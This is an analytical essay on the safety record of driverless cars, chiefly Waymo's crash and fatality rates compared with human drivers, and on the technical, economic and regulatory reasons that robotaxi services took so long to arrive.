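The cars also seem to have improved. An example on Waymo's site gives 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting those crashes and miles from the current totals leaves 46 crashes in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. Unless Waymo changed how it counts, the rate has halved. These totals don't show how safe any one version is in any one city. Jang's insurance paper estimated that an insurer pricing the risk in a city should give that city's own record less than half the weight and give the rest to evidence from elsewhere.

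### What is known about deaths

Waymo's driverless cars had been involved in three fatal crashes by August 2026, according to *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a page by the law firm Reyes Law. The records don't establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A speeding vehicle slammed into a line of cars at a traffic light and killed a passenger in one of them. An empty Waymo was among the six vehicles struck, Highways News' *San Francisco* reported.
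- **Tempe, September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian while turning right, according to the company. Another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and drove off (Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona*, 2025).
- **Dallas, August 2026.** Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported that the Waymo was not to blame.

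Only the first two fall within the 271.3 million miles. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, whether or not their drivers were at fault, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove.

Waymo's two fatal crashes are fewer than the six expected at the human rate, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer over the same distance about 6 percent of the time. By the formula for required mileage, Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its fleet is no worse than human drivers. With two fatal crashes, it needed about 286 million, slightly more than it had driven. The fleet probably passed that distance in the summer, but the third fatal crash raised the requirement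 to about 350 million. If Waymo's true rate is half the human rate, it would need around 560 million miles to show that its rate is lower.

These figures are rough, because the human rate isn't weighted by where Waymo drives. They also include crashes regardless of fault, so a car hit while waiting at a light counts the same as one that runs a red light. If human drivers start about half of the fatal crashes they are in, one would expect them to start three over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Waymo's cars are not known to have started any, which would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time if they started fatal crashes at the human rate. Both calculations suggest, but do not prove, that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers.

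The reduction in deaths could well be smaller than 95 percent. Waymo's count of three serious-injury crashes includes fatal ones, and two of the three are presumably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. For human drivers, only about one such crash in ten is fatal, though with numbers this small the difference may be chance.

Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. It points instead to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But replaying crashes caused by people can't reveal faults that only software would have.

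### Cruise, Tesla and the Chinese fleets

Waymo's record does not show that driverless cars in general are safer than people. The IIHS team counted 41 crashes of Cruise's driverless cars that a reasonable person might have reported. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles, so its rate was around eight per million miles, more than three times Waymo's rate in San Francisco in 2023. The two companies drove on different streets and at different hours, and Cruise's mileage is approximate, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Waymo's record reflects the quality of its own system.

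Zoox had ten such crashes, most in cars with a human supervisor aboard. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because it had no mileage data for the other companies (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). California's new reports on commercial services should help provide that data.

Tesla has the most crash reports for Level 2 systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the number of Teslas on the road than to the risk per mile. Supervised miles are also a poor guide to the software's safety. In San Francisco, test cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as human drivers did, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024).

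Tesla has done little unsupervised driving, which is the relevant evidence. By Waymo's human benchmark, people would have about four injury crashes and 0.2 serious-injury crashes over the one million miles that Tesla had reported by about September, so even a perfect record would be almost no evidence about serious injuries. If all of the 10 million miles that Tesla announced in December were unsupervised, people would have about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than people would still have about a 12 percent chance of having none. Ten million miles would be enough for a useful comparison of minor injuries, but only if Tesla separated its unsupervised miles from its other miles and counted crashes the same way as the benchmark.

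These studies don't show how Baidu, Pony.ai or WeRide compare with human drivers either. The US crash reports don't cover their services in China and the Gulf, and American benchmarks wouldn't suit the traffic there. A comparison would need the distance driven, crashes sorted by severity, and the human crash rate on the same streets in Wuhan or Abu Dhabi, not just ride counts like Baidu's.

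## Why driving took so long

When self-driving cars caught up with people depends on the measure. They could complete a set course by the end of the 2000s and carry the public around a limited area without supervision by 2020. It took Waymo until October 2023 to drive enough miles to show that its cars injured fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

### Three dates for catching up

| Measure | First instance | Done routinely, or shown statistically |
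| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing a set course | October 2005 in the desert, November 2007 in the mock city | Mid-2010, when Google's cars finished the last of ten 100-mile routes |
| Driving unsupervised in a limited area | October 2015, for one ride | October 2020, when Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix |
| Fewer injury crashes per mile | Unknown | With miles through October 2023 |
| Fewer serious-injury crashes per mile | Unknown | With miles through January 2025 |
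| Fewer deaths per mile | Unknown | Not yet |

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks blames many bad forecasts on people who jump between the time scales of research, demonstration and deployment. The table shows how far apart those time scales can be. Cars completed courses first partly because developers could keep trying. Google, for example, needed only one successful run on each of its ten routes.

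Unsupervised driving grew slowly at first. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* covers more than 6.1 million automated miles around Phoenix. Only 65,000 of them were driverless, and Waymo took until September 2020 to drive those. In 2023, the company gave the public more than 700,000 driverless rides (Waymo, 2023).

Human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes over 65,000 miles, too few for anyone to tell whether Waymo's cars were safer than people in 2020, though they may already have been. By October 2023, Kusano and colleagues had data from 7.14 million miles. Waymo's cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, or about four crashes instead of 20 over that distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* needed 56.7 million miles of data to find a statistically significant difference in serious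 injuries.

*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found that self-driving test cars crashed once every 42,017 miles between September 2014 and March 2017, while conventional cars went about 500,000 miles between crashes. But the test-car count included many minor bumps, and 60 percent of those crashes happened at a relative speed below 10 mph.

The date also depends on the company. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars had about 14 crashes of any kind per million miles in their first million or so, and Cruise's had about 60, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. Estimates for human ride-hail drivers there ranged from 16 to 51, so Waymo was at least level with people on this measure while Cruise was still behind.

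An explanation for the delay has to account for the thirteen years between the mock-city race and the first public service, and for the slow expansion after that.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The ride went perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described what followed as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine, and each further nine, starting with 99 percent, takes as much work as the one before.

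The table shows a car improving from 99 percent to 99.99999 percent of miles driven without a serious failure. The last column assumes 100 test cars that each drive 100 miles a day.

| Miles without a failure | Average miles per failure | Chance of a perfect 60-mile drive | Time for the test cars to have ten failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 100 | 55% | 2.4 hours |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 94% | 1 day |
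| 99.99% | 10,000 | 99.4% | 10 days |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | 99.94% | 100 days |
| 99.9999% | 1 million | 99.994% | 2.7 years |
| 99.99999% | 10 million | 99.9994% | 27 years |

Even a car in the first row gives a perfect 60-mile ride more than half the time, so Karpathy's ride in 2014 could have come from a car in any of the six rows. Human drivers have a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles, which is between the fourth and fifth rows. They have a death every 84 million miles, which is almost a full row past the end of the table.

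Karpathy thinks Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, gaining the five nines between the table's first and last rows would take 8 to 12½ years, which is most of the time between the mock-city race and Waymo's opening. The comparison is rough, because nobody measured failures the same way throughout, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many nines its first service needed.

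The claim that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is more doubtful, because each nine makes the remaining faults ten times rarer. The work per nine can stay constant only if finding faults becomes ten times easier each time, through larger fleets or better simulation.

Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, co-founder of the trucking company Starsky Robotics, gave a much higher estimate in an essay about its closure in March 2020. He wrote that getting from "sometimes working" to statistically reliable took 10 to 1,000 times more work, according to FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky’s failure*. Suppose ten people build a 99 percent demonstration in a year. Five more nines would take another 25 person-years by Karpathy's rule and 100 to 10,000 by Seltz-Axmacher's. GM spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise without finishing the job, so the higher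 estimate looks closer to the truth, though Karpathy may have been thinking of a more mature starting point.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) explains why the later nines of reliability are especially hard for software that learns from data. A neural network improves in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how to change the network's internal numbers so that it does better on each one, and applies the average change. If only one moment of driving in a million matters for safety, the changes calculated from the other 999,999 cancel out over the long run but add noise to every batch.

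Liu and Feng show that, under certain assumptions,

variance with all the data ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with only the critical moments

where ρ is the share of moments that are critical. When ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times higher, so the training program would need about a million times as many examples to get an equally steady signal. The problem also gets worse as the car gets better, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

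The formula assumes that the training updates from ordinary moments are as large as those from critical ones, which is roughly true early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random. It also assumes that the network learns nothing useful, on average, from ordinary moments.

Training a network to recognize rare objects is also difficult. Researchers have methods for training when common objects outnumber rare ones, but Liu and Feng write that these usually work for ratios below 1,000 to one, and that the ratio in driving often exceeds a million to one.

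The obvious remedy is to train mainly on the critical moments, but someone has to decide which moments are critical. An earlier version of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) warns against using only crashes, because the network also needs near misses to learn what worked. Even a recording of a crash may begin with many seconds in which nothing dangerous happens.

Much academic research now goes into finding or inventing dangerous situations. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues reviewed 110 studies of such situations in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025) and found that 87 identified or generated new ones. They also note that the leading companies keep most of their methods secret, so it is hard to know how far the industry has solved the problem.

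Rare events are the main reason good demonstrations came so long before good services. They are also why the first services covered small areas, because a car that stays in one dry suburb meets fewer kinds of rare event.

People learn to drive in under a hundred hours, as Liu and Feng point out, and most have never seen a mattress fall off a truck before they have to avoid one. Such rare events are therefore a problem only for a learner that needs many examples of each. Liu and Feng hope that models with more general knowledge will need fewer examples.

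Some of the worst failures also involved common situations. Uber's test drivers routinely encountered jaywalkers before the Tempe crash, and Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin. Both companies had plenty of examples and still got the design or the fix wrong.

Liu and Feng overstated how much the curse of rarity was holding the industry back. They wrote in June 2024 that no Level 4 vehicles were commercially available. That was true of cars a person could buy, but Waymo was already selling 50,000 driverless rides a week.

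### People who react to the car

Predicting what other road users will do is hard partly because their actions can combine in so many ways. If five people near a junction can each do one of three things, there are 243 combinations. Each person's choice also depends partly on what the others and the car do.

Dangerous behavior is also uncommon, so even an accurate prediction system will raise many false alarms. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 near the curb is about to step out in front of the car. A system that detects 99 percent of these people and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will brake for about 100 harmless pedestrians for every one who is about to step out. Such a car would be unbearable to ride in and would often get hit from behind. To reduce false alarms to one per correct alarm, the system could misjudge only about one harmless pedestrian in 10,000.

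Driverless airport shuttles have long worked on enclosed tracks, which is good evidence that other people are a large part of the difficulty. California's test-car reports also support this. Between 2014 and 2017, other drivers rear-ended test cars about twice as often as conventional cars were rear-ended in minor crashes, according to *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*. The test cars were probably driving in ways that people behind them didn't expect.

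By 2020 Waymo's software had become good at following other cars, the most predictable part of this task. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* lists only one case in which a Waymo would have hit the vehicle ahead. Another driver had cut in and braked immediately, apparently on purpose. The Waymo's safety driver intervened, and the collision occurred only in a simulation of what the car would have done otherwise.

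Driverless vehicles reached city streets before freeways, even though freeways have no pedestrians, cyclists or cross traffic, which suggests that other road users were not the main obstacle. Waymo opened its city service near Phoenix in 2020. Aurora's driverless trucks began running on freeways in 2025, and Waymo offered the public freeway rides only that November. Mistakes are more dangerous at high speed. A car at 65 mph needs almost seven times the braking distance of a car at 25 mph and hits with almost seven times the energy. A car in trouble can usually just stop on a city street, but stopping in a freeway lane is much more dangerous.

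### Why driving wasn't like Go

Computers mastered board games much faster than driving. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, learned to play Go at a superhuman level in days. It started with only the rules and played 4.9 million games against itself in the first three days.

Go has around 10³⁶⁰ possibilities, according to Liu and Feng, but its rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Each game ends in a clear win or loss, and losing harms no one. Driving simulators, by contrast, rely on guesses about how people will behave. A drive without a crash may still have been dangerous, and a mistake on a real street can kill someone.

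Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with DeepMind's AlphaZero in *AI as normal technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that the cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data, which improved the software. This took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because safety concerns limited how much each round could expand on the one before.

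Waymo's driverless mileage shows what these rounds looked like.

| Driven by the end of | Total driverless miles | Increase since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2020 | 65,000 | — |
| October 2023 | 7.14 million | 110-fold in 37 months |
| January 2025 | 56.7 million | 8-fold in 15 months |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 5-fold in 17 months |

On average, the total grew tenfold every 19 months. Each tenfold increase lets a company look for faults that are ten times rarer, so one would expect it to gain one nine of reliability in about that time. Karpathy's estimate for Tesla works out to one nine every 20 to 30 months. The two figures may be similar by chance, since they come from different companies and different years.

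Slow feedback also makes it hard to tell whether a change has helped. To show that an update has halved the number of failures, with the same level of confidence as in the RAND calculation, engineers need to drive about 12 times the average distance between failures. The 100 test cars would cover that distance in three hours if a car fails every 100 miles, but they would need 34 years if it fails every 10 million miles.

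Stanley's distance between human interventions rose 20-fold in about seven months before its race, while Waymo's miles per disengagement took five years to rise 24-fold. These figures measure different things on different roads, but the rates of improvement differ so much that some of the slowdown is probably real.

More data alone didn't solve the problem, though, because how much a company learned from each mile also mattered. When Waymo opened its service, Tesla's customers had driven far more supervised miles than Waymo's test cars, but Tesla didn't remove the last employee from some of its taxis until more than five years later. Waymo had better sensors and maps, and it trained staff to report problems.

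Simulation, including self-play, is the other way around slow feedback, but building a realistic enough simulator was itself part of the delay.

### The trouble with a human backup

Developers can improve most products gradually while customers use them. This is harder with self-driving cars because drivers would need to reduce their supervision only as fast as the software improves, and in practice people stop paying attention long before it is ready.

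Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and an alert driver fails to correct one mistake in 1,000. The car crashes every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software until it makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has relaxed and now fails to correct one in ten. The car still crashes every 100,000 miles, even though the software is a hundred times better. Without the driver, it would crash ten times as often.

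Psychologists knew long before self-driving cars that people get worse at watching for rare events as time passes. In an experiment that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and looked for occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

Watching the road isn't always enough either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that drove itself almost perfectly on a test track for about half an hour. The car then approached an obstacle it would not avoid. The drivers knew the system had limits and that they were responsible, and some got reminders to keep their eyes on the road. Even so, 21 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, presumably because they had come to expect the car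 to avoid it.

These results help explain what Google saw when employees supervised its highway driving system in 2012, and why the company gave up on that product. They also mean that a company has to make a large jump in reliability before it can remove the driver, and that it earns little from the technology until then.

But inattention doesn't explain why that jump took so long. Developers could still test with trained staff, and in San Francisco test cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as Uber's human drivers. Companies could also proceed gradually by starting in small areas with few passengers and having remote staff available to help the cars. Tesla did sell a supervised system to the public and could pay for development that way, but it still reached driverless operation later than Waymo.

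### Did machine learning fall short?

In 2007 computers were poor at recognizing what was around them, and even Boss could identify other vehicles only crudely. In 2012 a deep neural network won the leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Fast graphics chips had made training such a network practical. Before then, probably no company could have run a driverless service in ordinary traffic, however much it spent.

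Weak perception is therefore a good explanation for the first five years of the delay, but it explains the next eight less well. Google's cars had already completed their ten routes by 2010, and Karpathy had his perfect ride in about 2014.

In the interview, Patel raised the possibility that perception remained a problem for longer. A car has to detect a person in the road and also understand, for example, that the person is waving it down a side street. Patel suggested that developers spent much of the decade building this kind of common sense, which AI models trained on huge amounts of text and images now provide from the start. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of it they provide. Waymo opened its first service near Phoenix in 2020, years before it described using such a model in its cars. That service didn't need the newer models, though they may have made expansion easier.

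Seltz-Axmacher thought the problem was more basic, because machine learning would probably match human drivers only at Level 3, where a person still has to take over when asked. He advised against basing a business on AI that made safe driving decisions by itself, and predicted that companies doing so would lose momentum over the next two years. Starsky instead had remote drivers watch each truck constantly and take the controls when necessary, including for the last miles of a delivery. Seltz-Axmacher blamed Starsky's closure mostly on timing, writing that the field was "too overwhelmed with the unmet promise of AI" to focus on a practical solution, according to FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations*.

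He was right that many companies would run out of money or patience, and several did by the end of 2022. But Waymo disproved his main claim, about the technology, within seven months by opening a Level 4 service. His essay is still good evidence about the state of machine learning in early 2020, because it shows that someone who had put a truck on a public highway with nobody inside could reasonably conclude that the available software would not be good enough.

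Sensor prices are a weaker explanation for the delay. The rooftop laser that Boss and Junior used sold for about $75,000 in its early years. At that price, one laser for each of a thousand robotaxis would have cost $75 million, less than 1 percent of what GM spent on Cruise. Expensive sensors made a private self-driving car impractical and hurt the profits of a taxi fleet, but they didn't keep a well-funded company from opening a service.

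### Law, trust and money

If regulation had been the main obstacle, driverless cars should have appeared soon after states allowed them. They didn't.

| State | When the law was no longer an obstacle | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Florida | 2016, when a new law dropped the requirement for a human in the car | Argo began driving in Miami with nobody at the wheel in May 2022 |
| Texas | September 2017, under a new state law | Argo did the same in Austin in May 2022 |
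| Arizona | By late 2017, when Waymo was testing there with nobody at the wheel | Waymo opened to the public in October 2020 |
| California | August 2023, when Waymo could charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco | Waymo was already giving such rides for free and expanded quickly |

In Arizona, which hardly regulated it, Waymo took about three years to go from its first tests without a driver to a public service. In Texas and Florida, about five and six years passed before any company started. California appears to be the only state where the law held back a car that was ready, and it delayed paid rides there by less than a year. California's stricter rules could still have influenced companies elsewhere, since many of their engineers and test cars were in the state. But California had allowed testing with safety drivers since 2014, and the cars needed the most work at that stage.

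Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits these dates because it doesn't depend on regulators. A company that believes a fatal crash would ruin it will expand slowly even where the law allows it to go faster. Cruise expanded quickly, and its robotaxi business shut down after a 2023 crash that seriously injured a pedestrian.

Liability probably delayed robotaxis less than private self-driving cars. A robotaxi operator owns its fleet and pays for the damage it causes, like any other taxi company. A carmaker that sold an unsupervised car would take on the risk of every trip its customers made in it, for years after the sale. This may help explain why Tesla's customers still have to supervise their cars.

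Public trust is harder to judge. Shimanuki and colleagues warn that continued crashes could erode it and delay adoption. Some people have disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on the cars' hoods. But tens of thousands of people signed up in each city where Waymo launched service in August 2026, so a lack of willing passengers hadn't delayed those launches.

Money had a larger effect, though mostly on which companies survived. Starsky raised only $20.3 million, while its rival TuSimple raised about $298 million, according to FreightWaves. Seltz-Axmacher complained that investors couldn't see safety work and were more impressed by software that could sometimes change lanes. He said they also expected founders to lie, so they discounted claims of a very low risk of death. If he was right, investors rewarded impressive demonstrations over reliability, which the industry needed most.

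Still, investors lost patience largely because the cars weren't ready, so the shortage of money was a result of the technical delay as well as a cause. Waymo always had a rich parent company and still took more than eleven years from the start of Google's project to its first public driverless service.

Costs mattered more after 2020. Karpathy told Patel that Waymo had so few cars because they weren't economical after counting investment, operations and maintenance. He also said self-driving wouldn't be finished until people no longer needed a driver's license. Alphabet's losses since then support his point about the economics, although a year after he spoke Waymo had about 4,000 cars.

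### How well the explanations fit the dates

Waymo reached 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, sixteen and a half years after the mock-city race. Nearly thirteen of those years passed before any company opened a driverless service to the public.

For most of those thirteen years, the cars were not capable enough to drive without safety drivers. Without them, Google's 2015 test cars would have matched the human rate of police-reported crashes only if fewer than one in 240 disengagements had prevented such a crash. By 2020 that threshold was one in ten. It seems unlikely that caution alone kept the 2015 cars from the public.

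Part of the time after 2020 also went into making the cars more capable, because San Francisco was a harder place to drive than suburban Phoenix. The rest went into getting permits and building and funding the fleet.

The table lists the explanations from best to worst by how well they fit these periods.

| Explanation | 2007 to 2012 | 2012 to 2020 | 2020 to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare events | Weak | Strong | Strong |
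| Slow feedback | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
| Weak perception and computing | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Other road users | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Capital and unit costs | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Inattentive supervisors | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| Regulation, liability and trust | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

Rare events and slow feedback are hard to separate as causes, because feedback is slow mainly when failures are rare. Rare events rank first because they also explain why each new city or type of road brings new problems, such as the flooded road in San Antonio. Neither explains much of the delay before 2012, when the cars failed so often that engineers could easily find faults to fix.

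Perception comes third because it has the clearest starting and ending dates, but it explains only the early part of the delay well. Other road users made driving hard throughout, so they explain every period moderately well. But their behavior changed little between 2007 and 2020, so it can't explain why companies succeeded when they did.

Capital ranks in the middle because it had little effect on when the first service opened but a large effect on how fast services grew. Drivers' inattention influenced what companies chose to build and led Google to drop an early product. Regulation ranks last because the longest waits were in states that already allowed self-driving cars.
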